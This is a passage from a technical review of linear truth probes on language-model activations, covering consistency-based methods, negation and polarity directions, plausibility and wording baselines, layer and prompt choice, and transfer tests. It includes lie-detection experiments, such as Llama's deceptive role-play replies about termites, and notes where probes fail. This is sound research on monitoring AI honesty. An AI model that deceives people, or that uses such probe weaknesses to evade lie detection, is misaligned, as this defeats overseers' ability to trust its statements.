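Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words, can satisfy the consistency requirement. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features besides truth would. For the proof, let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 otherwise, and set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms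 of the loss are zero.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on film reviews with the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Every unsupervised method they tried fell to 50% accuracy at identifying whether the review was positive. Many CCS probes identified the random word perfectly, but others that differed only in their starting values did not.

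A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have detected her opinion itself, because a probe could also predict it by detecting whether the final answer repeated the word she used.

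In another test, the prompt implied Alice's opinion instead of stating it, by describing her as someone who dislikes capitalism and always misclassifies texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the same wrong answer as Alice on company texts, though they did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods were much less affected.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with a method that takes the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired activations and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than expected from their accuracies. This suggests that much of the result comes from the contrast pairs, and that both methods find whichever difference is most prominent.

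Logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments. Labels keep the probe from learning a random distraction, because a random word doesn't help predict them. They don't help when the distraction is correlated with truth throughout the training set, so the choice of statements matters for supervised probes too.

Marks and Tegmark focused their study on that choice. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements in fixed templates and added opposites, pairing "larger than" statements with "smaller than" ones and city statements with their negations. Training probes on both statements and their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, regardless of the fitting method.

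The effect on steering was less consistent. Adding negated city statements raised the scores of the difference of means in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.77 and 0.90 to 0.85 and 0.97, on the scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete reversal. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the scores from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, even though the resulting probe classified translations more accurately. Marks and Tegmark could not explain the drop.

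### Why probes fail on negated statements

In the tests by Levinstein and Herrmann, Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on negated sentences. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a model that has two truth directions:

activation = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p, the polarity, is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones.

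| Statement | τ | p | τp | Activation minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Canada | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Canada | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |

The product τp is +1 when the city and country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that models represent something like "close association", which matches truth in affirmative sentences and is the opposite of truth in negated ones. The small model of Ravfogel and colleagues detects the same property.

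Suppose a researcher trains a difference-of-means probe only on affirmative sentences. Apart from scale, its direction is t_G + t_P. If the two directions are at right angles and have lengths g and q, a statement's score, measured from its dataset's average, is

(t_G + t_P) · (τ t_G + τ p t_P) = τ(g² + p q²)

With g = 1 and q = 2, affirmative sentences score 5τ and negated ones score −3τ. A true negated sentence then scores −3 and a false one scores 3, so the probe classifies negated sentences backwards. With g = 2 and q = 1, the scores are 5τ and 3τ, and the probe works on both. If g and q are equal, every negated sentence scores 0, and the probe can't distinguish true ones from false ones. The same training set can therefore produce a probe that works on negated sentences, can't separate them, or gets them backwards, depending on the model and layer.

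Training on both polarities removes this dependence. If the training set has equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, and each statement is centred on the average for its polarity, t_P cancels from the difference of means and leaves only t_G. Every statement then scores τg², up to a scale factor.

In layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bürger and colleagues found a result close to the case where g and q are equal. A probe trained on affirmative statements did not separate true negated statements from false ones. The direction t_P alone had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.98 across both. The inversion that Poulis and colleagues found in earlier layers corresponds to q being larger than g, and the balance between g and q changes with depth.

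A probe that ranks statements correctly within each polarity can still misclassify them if it uses one threshold for both, because μ also differs between affirmative and negated datasets. Suppose true statements score 4 and false ones −4, but "not" adds 5 to every score. False negated statements then score 1, and a threshold of 0 classifies them as true. Bürger and colleagues' method, TTPD, handles this by also finding a direction that separates negated from affirmative statements. It then fits a logistic regression to only two numbers, the statement's position along t_G and its position along the polarity direction.

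The researchers compared TTPD with three other methods, all trained on both polarities. One test used simple statements on topics missing from the training data. The other used 104 replies that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave in role-play, such as an estate agent's answers about termites. One researcher had sorted the replies by hand into clear lies and clear truths.

| Method | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on role-play replies |
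|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

On new topics, the three supervised methods score within 3 points of each other. The gaps are larger on the role-play replies, but results there also vary more between training runs, with standard deviations of 8 points for logistic regression and 12 for CCS. The test also covers only 104 replies from one model, which is too small a sample to settle which method is best for detecting lies. Still, the results suggest that a method that does best on statements like its training data can lose its advantage on other text.

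The model with two directions is only an approximation. Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for true and for false statements in each dataset, which removes variation unrelated to truth. Two directions explained more than 60% of the remaining variation, but only about 10% of the variation in the original activations. They found no third major direction when they added German sentences and statements joined by "and" or "or". But when they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. That probe failed on other topics, so some of the information about truth is specific to a topic.

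In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and they propose a probe with more than two classes. It combines multiple-instance learning, which uses labels for groups of examples, with conformal prediction, which adjusts predictions to a chosen error rate.

### Plausibility and wording as rival explanations

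A probe might also succeed by detecting how plausible a sentence sounds. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it. It was 0.85 for city statements and 0.95 for Spanish translations, so on these datasets a plausibility detector would look like a good truth probe. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false.

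This reversal makes the explanation testable. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These plausibility probes did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements were less probable. Truth probes trained on both polarities did well on negated statements too, so they can't have relied on plausibility alone.

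Steering by plausibility still had a surprisingly strong effect on the models' answers. When Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2-13B with the difference of means from the plausibility data, the direction scored 0.70 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.54 for the reverse. They suggest this may be because true translations are much more probable than false ones. Steering a model successfully on affirmative statements is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

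A simpler possibility is that a statement's wording predicts its label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this with classifiers that use only the words, word pairs and short runs of characters in each statement, not a language model's activations. The classifiers are trained on the same kind of labelled data as the probe. A probe has to beat this wording-only baseline before its accuracy can count as evidence about the model.

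When training and test statements came from the same dataset, the baseline scored between 0.45 and 0.65 on nine of Marks and Tegmark's eleven datasets. On the other two, "larger than" and "smaller than", it scored 0.99 and 0.97. All the numbers in these statements are between 51 and 99, so a statement that begins "ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true. A score of 0.99 from a probe trained and tested on such statements is therefore very weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

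Training on one dataset and testing on another is more informative, because the verbal cues usually don't carry over. Garg compared the baseline's accuracy with that of Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes in four such tests, where chance accuracy is 0.50.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
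| Cities, both polarities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top two rows, the probes score far above a baseline that is at chance. Garg expresses the difference as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline. For the translations in the first row, this is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%. Surface wording can't account for the results in these two rows, which are also the two tests whose training data included opposites.

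The training data for the bottom two rows had no opposites, and both the baseline and one of the two probes scored below chance. In number comparisons, a high first number makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false, so a classifier that learns this cue gets every test statement wrong. The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 is what we would expect if it followed a similar cue. The 70B probe scored 0.55, barely better than guessing.

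The city result is harder to interpret. The negated dataset repeats every city-country pair from the training data with the label flipped, so a classifier that memorises pairs will get them wrong, as the baseline did when it scored 0.35. A linear classifier on the same words memorised less and scored 0.47. The 70B probe may also have memorised pairs, since its score of 0.37 is close to the baseline's, but a strong t_P direction would also produce a score below chance, and we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right. The 13B probe scored 0.75 with the same training statements, so their wording does not determine the outcome.

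A baseline near chance rules out only the cues that a simple classifier can learn from the training statements. Researchers need separate tests for plausibility and common belief, because both depend on knowledge of the world that a classifier trained on a few thousand sentences lacks.

### Building the training set

The evidence on negation suggests building the data in groups of four:

| | True | False |
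|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | The capital of Australia is Sydney. |
| Negated | The capital of Australia is not Sydney. | The capital of Australia is not Canberra. |

"Canberra", "Sydney" and "not" each appear in one true and one false sentence, so no single word predicts the label. The correct pairing of country and capital also appears once in each column, so a probe can't rely on how closely the two names are associated. All four sentences should go together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a probe can memorise a pair's label in training and then be tested on that pair with the opposite label.

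Sydney is a better false answer than a random city for the capital of Australia because many people believe it is the capital. Random substitutions produce sentences such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which a model can assign low probability to without representing truth. Including both affirmative and negated statements helps, but the correlations for cities, 0.85 and −0.63, differ in magnitude, so the effect of plausibility may not cancel completely. A researcher can check this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the true and false statements. Using plausible falsehoods is supported mainly by this reasoning and is less well tested than including negation.

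The statements should also cover several topics, with equal numbers from each. Bürger and colleagues had 1,496 statements about cities and only 164 about classes of animals. If they had used all of them, features specific to cities would have had about nine times as much influence on the probe as features specific to animal classes. So they sampled equally from each topic, and they tested the probe on a topic they had left out of training.

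Finally, the researcher should train a wording-only classifier on the same statements and test it on the same held-out data as the probe. If the classifier scores well above chance, the probe's own accuracy is hard to interpret, and the researcher needs to rewrite the statements or use a harder test. A score well below chance is also a warning, because wording cues learned from the training data then predict the wrong labels in the test data. Reporting accuracy separately for affirmative and negated statements reveals such reversals, whereas a probe that scores 95% on one and 5% on the other averages 50%, the same as a probe that has learned nothing.

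## Choosing the layer and prompt for the type of question

A researcher with a good training set still has to choose which layer to read, what text to put around each statement and which token to take the activation from. Most of the studies described so far fixed these choices early and tested simple facts. Poulis and colleagues varied the layer, the prompt and the difficulty of the statements, and found that all three affect which direction a probe learns and how well the probe works on other statements.

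### Nine tasks of increasing difficulty

Poulis and colleagues used nine sets of statements. The examples in this table are all true.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | It is the case both that the city of Lyon is in France and the city of Osaka is in Japan. |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Italy: Rome, Milan. |
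| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Italy: Rome, Cairo, Milan, Lima, Oslo. |
| Double counting over six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Italy and 1 in Peru: Rome, Cairo, Milan, Lima, Oslo, Tokyo. |
| One-step arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| Two-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| Three-step arithmetic | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

The six city tasks require the same kind of knowledge, so missing facts are unlikely to explain a difference between them. False sums are wrong by at most 10, so a model can't reject them on rough size alone. Each set has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true.

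The researchers tested two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion. They trained a separate logistic regression probe for each combination of task and layer. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless another model is named.

### Facts become readable earlier than sums

Probes for single facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32, and probes for negated facts and pairs of facts reached the same level by the middle layers. Arithmetic probes needed much later layers. At layer 12, a probe for one-step sums had an AUROC of about 0.65, well below its peak.

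A model only has to retrieve a fact to check that Paris is in France, but to check a sum, it has to work out the result and compare it with the one in the statement. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found that probes recovered the results of sums more accurately from deeper layers, eventually over 90% of the time, even when the model's own answer was wrong. The model seems to do the calculation itself, and the result does not seem to be available yet in early layers. If the probe were reading the two numbers and adding them, it should recover the result about as well as it recovers the numbers, but at layer 5 it did not.

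Counting tasks with five or six cities became readable in late layers, like arithmetic, whereas those with two cities followed the pattern of simple facts. Poulis and colleagues suggest that, with only two cities, the model checks each one against the country instead of keeping a count.

A high score in an early layer can be misleading. The probes for single facts in layers 4 to 10 ranked negated facts backwards, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues traced this to the two truth directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and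 colleagues argue that the earlier two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent property of truth directions.

It is hard to choose a layer by accuracy on held-out statements of the same kind, because almost every layer from 4 onwards does equally well on single facts. Another common method is to pick the layer where true and false statements differ most relative to the variation within each class, but that layer varied between tasks. A better check is to train a probe at each layer on one kind of statement and test it on another kind that reverses the likely shortcut, such as negated statements.

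In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for choosing a good layer automatically. They trained small neural-network probes to detect wrong answers and faulty summaries from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The best layer was consistently an intermediate one, but its position varied with the model and dataset. Their rule uses the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe them. The intrinsic dimension typically peaks in the middle layers and again near the output, and the rule chooses the earliest peak that the next few layers don't exceed.

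On five question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rule gave an average AUROC of 0.725. Choosing the layer where the probe had the lowest validation loss gave the same figure, while a rule borrowed from research on fine-tuning gave 0.603. On summaries with a Mistral model, the rule did better than validation loss, scoring 0.771 against 0.712. But Wang and colleagues tested each probe on held-out examples from its own dataset, so their results don't show whether the rule avoids layers where a probe reverses on new kinds of statement.

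### Asking the model to judge the statement

Most truth-probing studies give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The probe reads the activation at the final colon, just before the model would begin its answer.

For single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the direction found with the question in the prompt was almost at right angles to the direction found without it. For counting and arithmetic, the two directions were more similar in the last layers. Differently worded requests to judge the statement produced similar directions, though all these prompts also ended with "Answer:".

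Two probes can both separate true statements from false ones even if their directions are at right angles. For example, if true and false statements differ by (1, 1), probes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can each separate them. This helps explain why a probe trained on bare single facts failed badly at only some layers when the prompt included the question, even though the directions with and without the question were very different over a wider range of layers. Probes for counting tasks had a large and consistent drop in performance, while arithmetic probes had a smaller drop.

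Control experiments show which parts of the prompt matter:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the truth direction |
|---|---|
| Replace the colon after "Answer" with a full stop | Very little |
| Keep the question but remove "Answer:" | Stays close to the direction for bare statements |
| Keep "Answer:" but replace the question with nonsense or "Read the following sentence." | Moves away from the direction for bare statements, but less than with the question |

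The full effect therefore seems to require both a request for a judgement and a point in the text where the judgement is due. One possible reason is that the activation at "Answer:" encodes what the model is about to say, a role Marks and Tegmark had found for a separate group of activations. If so, adding the question could make the probe track the model's next assertion instead of its assessment of the statement, which would make the probe less useful for detecting lies. This remains a guess because Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' answers.

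Asking the model to judge the statements improved some transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks with bare statements, and 1.0 with the requests. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly with bare statements but reached 0.96 with the requests. Neither control prompt had this effect. In the Gemma models, the main improvement was in transfer from the counting tasks to simple facts, so a prompt that helps in one family of models may help with different tasks in another. In some cases, the requests made truth readable only at later layers, or less accurately. The delay was especially large for counting over two cities.

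Chat formatting can also affect how well a probe works. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes trained on plain text to factual statements in a chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance in layers 24 to 30. In Qwen 3 8B, it reached 0.99 at layer 24, so a layer number that works in one model can be useless in another. The template also shifted the scores by a constant, so a threshold set on plain text would be wrong in a chat even at layers with a high AUROC.

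Other text before the statement can also affect a probe. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that the truth directions with and without added context were at right angles in early layers and became more alike in the middle ones. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that supporting or contradicting text shifted a statement appropriately along the truth direction, but irrelevant text also had a sizeable effect. It is safest to train the probe on the prompt format in which it will be used and to measure how much irrelevant text changes its scores.

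### How difficulty limits a probe

Poulis and colleagues lengthened the lists of cities one city at a time. A probe trained and tested on two-city lists had an AUROC of about 1.0. The AUROC fell sharply with three cities, then changed little as the lists grew to five, where it was about 0.8. The need to count seems to cause the drop, since a list of three is only slightly longer than a list of two.

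At layer 25, the probe trained on two-city lists transferred poorly to five-city lists. Its AUROC was 0.57, barely above chance, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. The activations therefore contained usable information about whether the count was right, but the direction that worked for two cities captured little of it.

Arithmetic followed a similar pattern. A probe trained on one-step sums did much worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step ones. A probe trained on two-step sums still scored below 0.65 on three-step sums.

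The truth signal also became weaker relative to other variation in the activations. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variation among single-fact statements and 29% among pairs of facts, but only 3% for two-city counting and about 1% for five-city counting. For arithmetic, the share fell from 1.0% with one step to 0.5% with three. A probe can still work when the share is small, since true and false one-step sums separated clearly. But a small share leaves more unrelated variation that can disturb the scores when the statements change.

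Harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of difficulty and length, although the small change between three and five cities suggests that length was not the main problem in counting. They applied a linear probe only to the last token, so the missing information could be at another position or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

They also did not check how often the models could do the tasks. A model that often miscounts has no reliable truth signal to read, which could explain the gap between 0.82 and 1.0. Inability cannot explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.82, because both figures come from the same activations.

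All four models showed the same limit, but they are small and none is a reasoning model, which would work through a problem in writing before answering. The models had to finish all their counting or arithmetic while processing the statement. A model that had already written down the intermediate results might only need to look them up, and probes might then work on much harder problems, but these experiments didn't test that.

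### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these tasks have only two classes, but many sentences belong in neither. For example, "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" names places that do not exist, so a model has no knowledge that supports or contradicts it. A two-class probe still gives the sentence a score, which may be high.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad collected true and false statements about cities, medicines and word definitions, and added a third class of statements about invented names in each subject. They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They criticize earlier probes partly for using a single axis, which has no place for the third class. They also argue that factual labels can misrepresent what a model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered the name Bissau has no basis for classifying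 the statement as false.

Their probe uses the activations at every token, because they do not assume that the last one holds all the information. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for instance, there is nothing to judge until "Latvia". Training has three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that gives a high score to at least some tokens in true statements and low scores to all tokens in the others.
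2. Label the highest-scoring tokens as positive if they are in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia", and label all the rest as negative.
3. Fit a second linear classifier to these individually labelled tokens.

They repeat this for "false" and "neither", then combine the three scores into probabilities. Finally, they calibrate the output on separate labelled statements. For a chosen rate, such as 90%, the method returns a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at least that often. A set with two labels shows that the probe's output is uncertain.

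To test two-class probes fairly, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calibrated them in the same way and counted any uncertain result as "neither". These probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer, which for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct was "false".

Much of the improvement probably came from training on the third class. An ordinary three-class linear classifier that read only the last token did about as well as the new method on the subject it was trained on, but worse on other subjects.

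The researchers also found that the direction for "true" was not the exact opposite of the direction for "false", and concluded that models do not represent the two as simple opposites. A small example suggests a narrower conclusion. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 2), with equal numbers of each. The difference-of-means directions for one class against the other two are

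true: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, −1)

false: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 1) = (−1.5, −1)

The cosine between the two directions is about −0.38, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. If the invented statements averaged (0, 0) instead, halfway between the other two classes, the directions would be exact opposites. So the cosine can be above −1 because the invented statements lie off the line between true and false, even if a single axis separates true statements from false ones perfectly.

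The same example shows why the definition of "true" matters. If a researcher counts the invented statements as true, the probe's direction becomes

(0.5, 1) − (−1, 0) = (1.5, 1)

which is the "false" direction reversed. The probe now separates false statements from everything else. A true statement with activation (0.5, −1) used to score 1.75, far above the halfway threshold of −0.125. It now scores −0.25, below the new threshold of 0.125, so the probe no longer classifies it as true. The model and its activations have not changed.

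Dies, Maynard and colleagues measured this effect in 16 real models in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). They trained probes like Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's to separate true statements from all others, then retrained them with different groups of statements added to the "true" class. Counting invented statements as true changed 4.8% of the probes' predictions for cities, 12.2% for medicines and 40.6% for word definitions. As in the example, most of the changes for word definitions were from "true" to "not true" (32.7% of all predictions for definitions). Adding statements from well-known fiction, such as ones about Gotham City, changed at most 8.2% of predictions.

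This may be because the activations for invented statements were close to those for ordinary true and false statements, while those for fiction formed a distant cluster that a probe could relabel with little effect on the rest. The mix of statements may also have contributed, because the set of word definitions had more invented statements (3,500) than true ones (2,469).

A probe should group "neither" statements with false ones if it is meant to flag every unsupported claim, and with true ones if it is meant to flag only claims that the model rejects. A three-class probe allows either grouping. However, invented names are only a substitute for real gaps in a model's knowledge, and a probe that detects an unfamiliar name may not detect that the model never learned which country a familiar city is in.

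### Choosing a token in the model's own answer

The last token is a reasonable choice for a short statement that the researcher has written, because the claim ends there. A model's own answer often continues after the claim. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, called such words the exact answer tokens and used another language model to find them. They then trained linear probes to predict whether an answer was correct from activations at different positions. These are the AUROCs for two models that are now old:

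| Position | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The exact answer was the best position in every case, though by only 0.02 for Llama on trivia.

The scores at the end of the question are taken before the model has written anything, so the probe can only estimate whether the model is likely to get the question right. A model's errors are concentrated on questions that are hard for it, and a probe can do fairly well by recognising those questions. When the task is to judge given statements, a researcher can remove this cue by pairing a true and a false version of the same sentence.

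By contrast, the probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) read one model's activations while it processes another model's response. At the last token before the response, their AUROC was only about 0.52.

Orgad and colleagues' probes did more than estimate a question's difficulty. When the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe scored highest, accuracy improved, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions where the model did not usually give the correct answer. Difficulty could not have helped the probe choose, because all 30 answers were to the same question. But the probe may still have followed the model's opinion of each answer. Lu's probes, also trained on models' own answers, followed the model's opinion even after Lu controlled for answer length and the probability the model gave each answer.

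In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues examined where a probe's information about an answer comes from. In 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, they stopped later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". Some of the probe's predictions changed sharply, while others hardly changed. Blocking random words in the question had little effect.

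The predictions that had not depended on the key words also stayed stable when the researchers removed the question entirely. These cases tended to involve obscure subjects and less accurate answers. Without a question, "It is Columbia" is neither right nor wrong, so the probe must have been using features typical of the model's correct or incorrect answers rather than checking whether Columbia was the capital the user asked about. Such a probe may be a useful warning of errors, but its score is weak evidence that the model has compared the claim with the facts.

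Finding the exact answer takes extra work, and in a long response there may be no single answer. Wang and colleagues suggest reading the end of the first sentence, because models often answer there and then continue with repetition or contradictions. In one of their examples, Llama begins its reply with "No" and ends it with "So the answer is yes". Stopping at the first sentence improved every detection method they tried. The improvement was much larger for Llama than for Mistral, which usually stopped soon after answering.

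Averaging over many tokens is another option, but the evidence is mixed. In *Grounding Probes*, averaging the activations over the whole response beat any single position in all 28 combinations of layer and model. Sadeghi and Becker, however, found that reading only the last token was significantly better than pooling scores in 8 of 12 comparisons, and never significantly worse. They had fitted their direction at the last token and then applied it to every other token, where the activations can have different averages and spreads. Their result therefore shows that a direction fitted at one position may not work at others, but it doesn't show whether a probe trained on all the tokens would do better.

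## Testing a probe on new subjects, wordings and kinds of truth

A probe that does well on held-out statements from its own dataset may have learned a pattern that works only in that dataset. Researchers check for this with transfer tests, in which they train a probe on one dataset and score it on others. The results conflict. Some researchers conclude that a model has one truth direction for all subjects, and others that it has a separate one for each task.

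### Running a transfer test

Suppose a researcher has three datasets, trains a probe on each and tests every probe on all three. The AUROCs form a transfer matrix, such as this invented one:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on chemistry | Tested on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chemistry | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Trivia | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The diagonal shows how well each probe does on held-out examples from its own dataset, and the other cells show transfer. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, summarise a matrix like this by its transfer gap:

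gap = mean of the diagonal cells − mean of the other cells

Here the gap is 0.85 − 0.72 = 0.13. Comparing each cell with the diagonal cell in its column gives more detail than this average. The cities probe scores 0.60 on trivia, only 0.04 below the 0.64 of a probe trained on trivia. The trivia probe scores higher on cities, at 0.70, but this is 0.28 below the score of a probe trained on cities.

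Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was wrong from a small set of individual neurons in its feed-forward blocks. For five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained classifiers on each of six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code) and tested them on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. They conclude that each domain has its own error-related neurons. But some of the gap may come from the method of selecting neurons, which gave unstable results even within a domain. When they retrained a classifier with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons used by either version were used by both.

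High transfer scores need checking too, because a probe can score well on a new dataset by using a shortcut that still works there. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie-detection probe for a small Qwen model that was trained on one subject and tested on another, using geography, science and history. It scored 1.000 on all six pairings. The probe may have learned a surface structure that the three datasets shared, a possibility that *Rift* raises but does not test.

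### Evidence for a general direction

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA alone, using Llama-2-7B-chat, now an old model. The probe was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

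They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested them on three others: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. The difference-of-means probe averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 65% for asking the model and 61% for a method based on the probability of the answer. With Mistral-7B, the probe reached 77% and the better alternative 64%. The variety of the training data mattered much more than the quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

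Some of this transfer may come from probes detecting GPT-4's style, because GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, while the true ones came from the original data. This is less of a concern for the sentence-completion datasets, which come with their own wrong endings. The difference-of-means probe scored between 60% and 73% on those datasets.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes transfer to other sentence forms. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones.

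| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge in more capable models, and that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the type of probe. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 (better than chance) as a success, so the table doesn't show where transfer was good enough to use.

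They also trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, using Llama-3.1-8B. These probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" statements on three topics. The probes also transferred to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, where they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

To test the probe in practice, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions. Of these answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that about 80% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but that it rejected only about 35% of all the wrong answers.

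### Evidence for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used the model's own answers instead of ready-made statements. They had models answer questions from seven datasets and trained logistic regression probes to predict which answers were correct. Three datasets tested factual recall, two mathematics, one biology and one reading comprehension. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, but other layers and models gave similar results.

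Probes transferred among the factual-recall datasets, but performance dropped sharply for most other combinations. The cosine between two probes' directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was usually below 0.5. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better, but this accounted for only 35% of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the numbers in each activation. Most pairs of sparse probes had less than 15% of these numbers in common. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower cosines, mostly below 0.17, for directions fitted to three sets of questions in five models.

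"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for the first of these results. Each of Qwen's activations is a vector of 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore indicate considerable overlap.

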